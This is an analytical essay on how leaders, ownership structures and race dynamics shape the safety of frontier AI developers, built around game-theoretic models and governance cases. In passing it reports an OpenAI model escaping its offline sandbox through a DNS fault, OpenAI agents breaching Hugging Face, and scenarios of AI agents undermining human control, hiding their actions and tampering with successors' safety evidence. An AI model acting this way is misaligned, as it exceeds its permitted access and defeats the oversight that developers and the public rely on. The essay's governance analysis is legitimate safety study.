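# How leadership, organisation and competition affect the safety of frontier AI projects

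## The decisions that make a frontier AI project safe or unsafe

A frontier AI project is an organised effort, private or state, to build AI systems at least as capable as any yet built. The company or state body that runs it is the developer. Most of the work follows a cycle. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well on text, code and practice tasks. In reinforcement learning, usually a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Staff then test the model and start using it themselves, and the developer offers it to customers. People can make each of these steps more or less dangerous. A developer's safety effort is the time, money and staff it devotes to lowering the chance of disaster, plus the capability it gives up for that purpose.

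The best-known developers in late 2026 are companies with different legal forms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and affected people alongside shareholders' returns. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes (The Korea Times, 2026, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which, like Meta, is an ordinary listed corporation. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Among Chinese developers, Alibaba is a listed company and DeepSeek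 is a private one that grew out of a hedge fund.

### Six decisions

Safety depends mainly on six decisions: starting a training run, using the new model internally, connecting it to tools, securing its weights, releasing it, and pausing.

**Starting a training run.** A developer commits to a run before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. In a company, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues normally decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which safeguards each level of capability requires. It gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out those rules, the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties most safeguards to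 release, but it also requires safeguards during development for models at its highest capability level, "Critical", even if the company doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

**Using the model internally.** A model can do harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists what OpenAI's employees may give a model access to at that stage: the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure.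 Anthropic's policy describes a further danger, that a model used heavily inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Permission for internal use normally comes from senior executives, and outsiders may learn of that use only afterwards. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed publicly, it allows itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis.

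**Connecting it to tools.** The same model is more dangerous with a web browser, a command line and a set of passwords than in a plain chat window. Executives may set the general rule, but much of the real decision falls to the research and infrastructure staff who configure the systems, and the rule works only if the configuration enforces it. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access that nobody had decided to give it. The model was running on a system meant to keep it offline, but it exploited a fault in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book.

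**Securing the weights.** Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security chiefs normally protect the weights, on a budget that executives set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and multi-party approval, which stops one person from getting access alone.

**Releasing the model.** Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect and remove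 a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report themselves only when the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. Whether such bodies could overrule a determined chief executive in practice depends on who controls the company.

**Pausing.** The chief executive can normally order a pause, and a company may give technical staff the means to stop a particular system at once. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家 reports that it has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Competition affects this decision more than any other. Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate,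 but it also argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in continuing, and the argument's strength depends on how much progress the others would make during the pause.

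State projects would probably distribute these decisions differently, judging by how governments run other strategic technical programmes. A head of government or a minister would authorise the project and its budget, and a programme director would start individual training runs and permit internal use within that mandate. The director might also decide whether to connect the model to ordinary office tools, but connecting it to weapons or intelligence systems would need the consent of the ministry or command that owns them. Security services would guard the weights. Release would often mean that a minister or the head of government authorised handing the system to the armed forces or an agency, and the public might never hear of it. A director could stop a faulty run, but the political leadership would decide on a pause that risked the country's lead.

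### Three bad outcomes

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and can no longer be corrected. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, describes how this could happen. In his scenario, AI systems take over AI research, perhaps within several months or perhaps only after several years. They then build increasingly capable successors, and the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than in almost a decade before. Meanwhile, developers train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could give the agents a motive to gather resources, undermine human control and hide what they have done.

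Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers express his subjective beliefs and aren't based on a precise model. He also concedes that the evidence is very uncertain on the crucial step, whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. The numbers are best read as one well-placed expert's rough estimate. Even so, a member of the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

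Outsiders can misuse a model even if it only follows instructions. A criminal group or a hostile state could get a capable model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, either through the developer's product or by stealing the weights. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, among other things, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In computer security, the danger is no longer remote. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

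Misuse by the project's own leaders gets less attention in company documents. An AI that follows instructions could still do harm if leaders told it to spy on opponents or help them seize political power. The four risk categories in OpenAI's governance framework are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A leader's abuse could fall under several of them, but none is specific to it. Anthropic addresses the problem more directly. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on internal use. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't.

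The distinction matters because an arrangement that lowers one of these risks can raise another. If a developer lets only a dozen trusted people use its best model, outsiders will find it harder to steal or abuse, but the dozen will hold a capability that nobody else can match or inspect, and fewer people will be able to notice the model misbehaving. Releasing the model widely weakens the leaders' monopoly but also gives criminals access. A chief executive with sole authority can quickly stop a dangerous training run, but can also order a secret one. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for concerning behaviour by staff and models. That should make a human conspiracy harder, but it relies on the honesty of the AI systems doing the search, and Anthropic warns that AI could by then be manipulating the evidence. Multi-party approval is unusual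 because it hinders both thieves and overreaching executives, though it slows decisions somewhat.

### Payoffs, enmity and the temptation to cut corners

It helps to have a scale for what each developer wants when reasoning about several at once, rather than one alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supplies a simple one. A developer's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if the winning project ends in disaster, whoever runs it.

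The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much a developer loses if a rival succeeds safely. At e = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. A developer can have a high e without hating its rival, simply because it expects the rival's leaders to abuse their success. The payoffs therefore include fear of misuse by a rival's leaders, but not misuse by the developer's own leaders, who would count it as success. The payoffs describe what developers want, and the public may rank the same outcomes quite differently.

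Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, with e = 0.6, can each be careful or cut corners. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one cuts corners, that one is certain to finish first. A careful winner always succeeds safely, while a winner that cut corners succeeds safely 80% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster.

If both developers are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If only one cuts corners, it gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 and its careful rival gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If both cut corners, each gets 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The table lists A's payoff first in each pair.

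| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.32, 0.80 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.80, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.56 |

A does better by cutting corners whether B is careful (0.80 against 0.70) or cuts corners too (0.56 against 0.32). The same is true for B. Both therefore cut corners, and each ends up with 0.56 and a 20% chance of disaster, although both would prefer 0.70 and no disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Developers can reach it without being reckless or misinformed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might get there gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

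Lower enmity can make mutual caution stable, but it doesn't guarantee it. In this example, a developer facing a careful rival gains by cutting corners whenever the added risk of disaster is below e/2. That limit is 30% when e = 0.6 and 10% when e = 0.2. At e = 0.2, the 20% gamble is no longer worthwhile against a careful rival, because being careful yields 0.90 and cutting corners yields 0.80. But a developer that expects its rival to cut corners still does better by doing the same (0.72 against 0.64). Mutual caution and mutual corner-cutting are then both equilibria, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Credible reassurance could be enough to keep both careful. At e = 0.6 it could not, because even a developer certain of its rival's caution gains by cutting corners, so the payoffs themselves would have to change.

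The example is deliberately simplified, since cutting corners rarely guarantees victory, care never guarantees safety, and the formal race model allows for degrees of precaution and unequal ability. But developers do have a reason to cut corners, because precautions can use computing power that could otherwise go to capability. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Competition can also lead a developer to loosen its own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI opened the way to releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

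On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as safety required and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a public listing might cloud such decisions, including whether to delay a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). What happens to such a pledge depends on the choices leaders make, the constraints their organisations place on them, and how competition changes the consequences of each choice.

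## How leaders' aims, beliefs and character affect risk

Several people who run frontier AI projects think the technology could end in disaster but are building it anyway. Altman told a San Francisco conference in September 2026 that the world was right to be afraid of AI, according to 444's *Az OpenAI vezetője szerint igazuk van azoknak, akik félnek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2026). Leaders usually justify building it by saying that somebody else would otherwise develop it first and handle it worse. How good a reason that is depends on what leaders want and what they believe about their rivals.

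### "If not us, someone worse"

Take a leader who is certain that a rival will go ahead. The payoffs are again 1 for the leader's own safe success, 1 − e for the rival's and 0 for a disaster. Call the risk of disaster p if the leader's project wins and q if the rival's does. A leader who goes ahead and wins can expect 1 − p. A leader who stands aside can expect (1 − q)(1 − e), because the rival succeeds safely with probability 1 − q and the leader values that success at 1 − e. Going ahead therefore pays if

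p < 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e).

The right-hand side equals q + e(1 − q), which is the rival's risk plus an allowance for enmity. It is the highest risk at which the leader would rather go ahead than let the rival do so. The table gives this limit for illustrative values, which are not estimates for any real developer.

| Rival's risk (q) | Limit at e = 0 | Limit at e = 0.1 | Limit at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
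| 10% | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 70% |

If the rival's project carries a 20% risk of disaster, a leader who doesn't care who wins should go ahead only if their own project is safer. A slight dislike of the rival (e = 0.1) raises the risk the leader would accept to 28%. At e = 0.5 the leader would accept 60%, although anyone who cared only about avoiding disaster would want the rival to win. High enmity also weakens the effect of the rival's precautions on the leader's decision. At e = 0.5, a rival that cut its risk from 40% to 10% would lower the leader's limit only from 70% to 55%.

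OpenAI's founders reasoned in much this way. In a May 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email contains both premises, a rival that will go ahead and some enmity towards it, but in discussing who should be first, Altman did not address how risky the new project itself would be.

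Musk was more hostile to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". He feared that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, replied that he shared this fear, according to The Tech Emails Files. But he and his colleague Greg Brockman objected on the same grounds to a structure for OpenAI that would have let Musk become a dictator if he chose. In December 2018 Musk put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant" at 0% and wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. Less than four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. A leader who decides whether to build AGI by predicting who will otherwise win can also get that prediction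 badly wrong.

Amodei fears that a state will win the race to build AI. He wrote in September that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a second argument, that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk from everyone's AI because other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and must match its practices if they want the same staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice after a few recruits have done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

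That concession matters because the inequality assumes that going ahead leaves the rival's risk unchanged. Suppose that e = 0.1, that the rival alone would have a 20% risk, and that a leader who enters has an even chance of winning. Standing aside is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the new competition makes both hurry, so that each has a 25% risk, entering is worth only 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.71, even though 25% is below the 28% limit. If the newcomer's example instead cuts the rival's risk to 15%, entering is worth 0.73 even if the newcomer's own risk is 30%. Whether entering is better therefore depends on which effect is larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic draws others into both races, towards better practices and towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence for the race towards better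 practices is largely his own recollection of how competitors reacted.

Altman now defends building AI on different grounds. "I believe in pluralism", he said on a podcast in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*. He described two ways for AI to go badly wrong, loss of control and one person, company or country becoming far too powerful, and said that several competing efforts were better than one. This argument against monopoly, including his own, would justify building AI even if every rival were careful.

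Hassabis and Zuckerberg talk less about the danger of somebody else winning. In *Demis Hassabis on our AI future* (2025), Hassabis told The Guardian that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He sounds as if rivals pushed him into going faster. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg promised to put very capable AI in the hands of individuals, in contrast to companies that he said wanted to direct it centrally. He later said that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars but that moving too slowly was the greater risk, by which he meant mainly a risk to Meta.

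Altman and Musk wrote their emails in private and a lawsuit made them public, so the emails are better evidence of motive than an essay or podcast meant to persuade. Amodei's second essay also deserves less weight because he published it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Still, the private and public reasons are similar enough that it would be a mistake to dismiss the fear of rivals as public relations.

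### When the rival would also stop

The argument fails if the rival goes ahead only because the leader does. The rival would then wait if the leader did, so going ahead should be compared with a world in which both wait.

Suppose the leader and the rival could both wait two years and then build with a risk of only 5%, each with an even chance of winning. At e = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.71 to the leader, so going ahead now is better only if p is below 29%, compared with 60% before. A leader whose project carries a 50% risk does better to go ahead if a rival with a 20% risk will do so regardless (0.50 against 0.40), but much better to wait if the rival would wait too (0.71 against 0.50). If the leader thinks the two responses equally likely, the limit on p is 44%. A leader's belief about the rival's reaction can therefore matter as much as any estimate of technical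 danger, and two leaders who each wrongly believe the other will go ahead regardless will both build.

Amodei's position depends partly on this belief. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and building it safely is possible. Mowshowitz had already objected, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that an earlier Amodei essay asserted without argument that others would go ahead regardless. He now wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, their disagreement is about enforcement and China; if not, the prospect of a rival going ahead was never his decisive reason for opposing a pause.

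The answer might be no, because leaders also differ in how much harm they think delay does. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that was then about 50% fatal, and within four years a new treatment made it 95% curable, according to a 2025 profile by Big Technology. Amodei told the interviewer that he got angry when people called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down. A person who counts the deaths that earlier cures would prevent will put a lower value on waiting than the 0.71 in the example. Amodei has nevertheless come to support slowing down. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from, but in his September essay he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

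Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise that somebody will inevitably build the technology. He argues that regulations and market incentives shape what companies do with a technology, and that an outright race between a few unencumbered companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He is surely right that governments could change what rivals do, but a chief executive has to decide whether to slow down before governments have acted. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so none wants to slow down first even if all agree that a slowdown would be safer. Expectations about what rivals will do can change, though. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon,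 a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American developers more viable.

### Why the most optimistic leader decides

Altman's pluralism has a drawback that he doesn't mention. With more independent projects, more people can take a dangerous and irreversible step on their own, and whoever takes it is likely to be the person who has most underestimated the danger.

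Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if people who care only about the common good each act on their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar winner's curse at auctions, in which the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

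Suppose, for example, that publishing a powerful model's weights would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 means no net effect. Each leader estimates this value with a standard error of 1 and publishes if the estimate is positive. A leader acting alone publishes only after overestimating the value by more than one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. With five leaders whose errors are independent, the chance that all five refrain is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. At least one therefore publishes 58% of the time, even though none of them is reckless or selfish and most of them judged correctly.

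Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage people from acting alone, and consider three ways to apply it. The group can deliberate and decide together, each member can privately correct for the curse, as a sensible bidder lowers a bid, or each can defer to what the group would decide, even while disagreeing. If the five leaders in the example corrected privately, each would have to require an estimate above roughly 0.8, instead of 0, before acting to bring the group's error back to 16%. They would do much better by pooling their judgments, going wrong about 1% of the time if they averaged their estimates and about 3% if they took a majority vote.

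*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Conformity can also block good steps. If the true value were +1 and each of the five leaders had a veto, at least one would wrongly use it 58% of the time. A researcher who publishes a warning against colleagues' wishes is also acting alone, as is a developer that pauses while others continue. The case for conformity is therefore strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing weights, and weak for a pause that a developer can soon end.

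Real AI projects fit the example imperfectly. The cost of training limits how many people can take the step, so five is a plausible number, but their errors are not independent because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same error, five leaders would be no more dangerous than one, but averaging their opinions would not help either. Leaders also don't care only about the common good. Enmity can make a leader willing to take a step even after estimating its dangers correctly.

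The two problems can also reinforce each other. Four leaders might hold back as long as they think everyone else will. If the fifth, the optimist, misjudges the risk and goes ahead, the other four will know that they have a rival, and may follow because of the "if not us, someone worse" argument.

Selection begins earlier, with who founds a company and who stays. Altman said that the people who left OpenAI to start rivals "only trust themselves" to build something with such high stakes. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) notes that the interviewer, not Altman, had named Amodei, Musk, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Asked whether the motive was disagreement over method or fear of concentrated power, Altman said that the two went together, since a person who thinks a rival's approach is bad cannot let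 power concentrate in that rival's hands. In the inequality, such a founder assigns the rival a high q and a high e. Altman has an interest in describing his competitors this way, but his own 2015 email about Google also fits the description.

People who judge the danger too great tend to leave. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both of "gambling with our lives". A resignation can warn the public, but it also leaves decisions about the next training run to a group that is, on average, slightly less worried than before.

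### What studies of chief executives show

A leader can misjudge p through bad luck or bad information. But some people consistently misjudge risk in the same direction, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure what happens when such people run companies.

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they held their own profitable stock options until the last year before the options expired. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, so a cautious one should cash in such options reasonably early. In a sample of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. When a deal was announced, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.90% under an overconfident chief executive and 0.12% under the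 others.

These executives were betting their own money on the same belief, so they weren't cheating their shareholders. The lesson most likely to carry over to AI is that sincerity, or a large personal stake in the outcome, doesn't protect against underestimating p. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because an acquisition costs money, investors judge it within days, and companies that want to expand may choose confident chief executives in the first place. The measure also wouldn't work on every AI leader, since Altman has no shares in OpenAI, a decision he now calls a mistake.

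Investors also have a reason to prefer overconfident leaders. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) found in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* that companies with overconfident CEOs obtained more patents and citations for a given amount of research spending, mainly in innovative industries. Such leaders are likely to be unusually common in a field like AI, where the founders had to believe in an improbable project for years.

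The evidence on narcissism comes from an industry closer to AI. *It's All About Me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Chief executives rarely sit personality tests for researchers, so the study used indirect signs of narcissism, such as the size of their photographs in annual reports, how often they said "I" in interviews, and how much more they were paid than the next-highest-paid executive. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results were more extreme and swung more from year to year, but were no better or worse on average.

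Such swings may not bother shareholders with many investments, but they matter a great deal for a technology that could cause a disaster, because the danger lies in the worst outcomes, not the average. As an illustration, if results follow a bell curve and a disaster means falling at least three standard deviations below the average, disasters happen about 0.1% of the time. If the spread grows by half while the average and the threshold for disaster stay the same, they happen about 2.3% of the time. Nobody has shown that narcissistic leaders widen the spread of safety outcomes in this way, and the 2007 study measured strategy and profits. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) found that the risk-taking of narcissistic chief executives responded less to recent performance and more to praise. If that holds in AI, such a leader would slow down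 less than they should after an incident in testing, and would speed up after admiring press coverage.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support a modest version of these claims. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms, Newman and colleagues, 2015) found that narcissists were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.16) but hardly any more effective as leaders (about 0.03). Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in who becomes a leader. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén, van Essen and colleagues, 2023) found that overconfident chief executives took more strategic risks. A board could not use these findings to predict what a particular person will do.

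In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people want power more than others do, are less scrupulous in getting it, and could do lasting harm if they controlled a very powerful technology such as advanced AI. They define malevolent people as those who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, traits that tend to occur together. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that a clever subject could not fake.

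Althaus and Baumann argue from history and personality research, and do not estimate how likely a malevolent person is to end up running an AI project. Their argument is most relevant to deliberate abuse, where a leader's intentions matter directly, and less relevant to loss of control, which a kind but overconfident leader could also cause. A state project may be more exposed than a company, because the leaders they use as examples rose through political movements, not software firms. The test for malevolence they want would be valuable, but it does not exist, and a leader with something to hide would have good reason to refuse it.

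Outsiders know about the character of individual AI leaders mostly from anecdote and testimony. Amodei's doctoral supervisor described him to Big Technology as the most talented graduate student he had ever had, and "kind of a proud person". The evidence about Altman is more serious. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company, and she testified in a lawsuit that Musk, another competitor, brought and lost. But she spoke under oath about a specific event, so her testimony is stronger evidence than a general complaint about Altman's honesty.

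### Whether a plan can rest on a trusted founder

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, argued in November 2026 that no plan for AI should rest on trusting one person. In an NPR interview two months earlier, carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said that all the companies say they want to build AI the right way, but there is no settled science of how to do that. She added that the public cannot be sure that companies with a competitor "breathing down their neck" will weigh the risks as the public would. Altman had said at the San Francisco conference that the world had to trust the companies to do the right thing, and that they would slow down or stop if safety didn't stay well ahead of capabilities.

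Toner's history with Altman may bias her view of him, but her argument doesn't depend on his being dishonest. Karpf makes much the same case against Amodei while allowing that his concern may be genuine. The studies of overconfidence support her argument too, since the executives who overpaid for acquisitions were sincere. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would notice. A founder who has spent years arguing that safe development is possible would have to conclude, when the company was worth most, that its founding idea was wrong.

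A company can rewrite its own safety rules when they become expensive, and investors will press it to do so, but a founder who believes in the mission and controls the votes can refuse. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November he announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that safety measures could slow it down and reduce its revenue. OpenAI's written framework, by contrast, allows it to follow a less careful competitor. This evidence suggests that a determined founder has sometimes been more cautious than a written rule required.

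This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The article does accept that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, for reasons that may have had little to do with it, so the episode doesn't show a founder defying angry investors. A harder test would be a long delay that let a competitor overtake the company and sent the shares down.

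Even if the reply is right about investors, it doesn't address the founder's own errors, because voting control protects bad decisions as well as good ones. A successor may also inherit the founder's votes without sharing the founder's convictions. Rules have a different weakness, because the chief executive may be the person who says whether they have been followed, which is the subject of Murati's testimony. Altman himself once proposed a check of this kind, in a November 2015 email to Musk that OpenAI later published. He suggested that the new organisation's bylaws require the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

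Toner's conclusion therefore holds despite the reply, although a founder's convictions are a useful extra defence against commercial pressure, and a board should consider them when it chooses a chief executive. But a plan should still work if the leader turns out to be mistaken or leaves. Amodei seems to agree, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants legislation.

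A rule also works only if somebody can make the chief executive obey it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, removed its founder, Jensen Huang, and then took him back. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* concluded that the directors had lost their credibility as quickly as OpenAI's directors did after firing Altman.

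## Who can overrule the chief executive

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. The law is much the same for frontier AI developers, but at several of them the chief executive or a few founders choose the directors. Even a board that can dismiss its chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

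### Votes, duties and dependence

Votes don't have to be proportional to ownership. A founder can keep shares that carry many votes each and sell shares with one vote each to the public. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Directors can legally dismiss a founder who holds most of the votes, but the founder can then replace the directors. Shareholders have often done well under such arrangements. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. High returns don't address AI risk, though, which falls largely on people who own no shares.

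Directors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for somebody else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company must serve the company and its shareholders, and directors of a charity must serve its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against other interests. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that this gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue a board for putting safety before profit, but the public could not sue a board for doing the opposite.

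Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Those suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83 for Anthropic, so about 24,000 shares would be enough. A safety-minded investor could bring a case but would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and reached a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

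Staff, investors and cloud suppliers cannot dismiss a chief executive, but each can put enough pressure on a board to make it reverse a decision. Researchers can leave and take their knowledge with them, investors can refuse to fund the next round, and cloud suppliers own the computers on which the models run.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary. Altman had helped to design this structure so that the directors would have no duty to increase profits. Three of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

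On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

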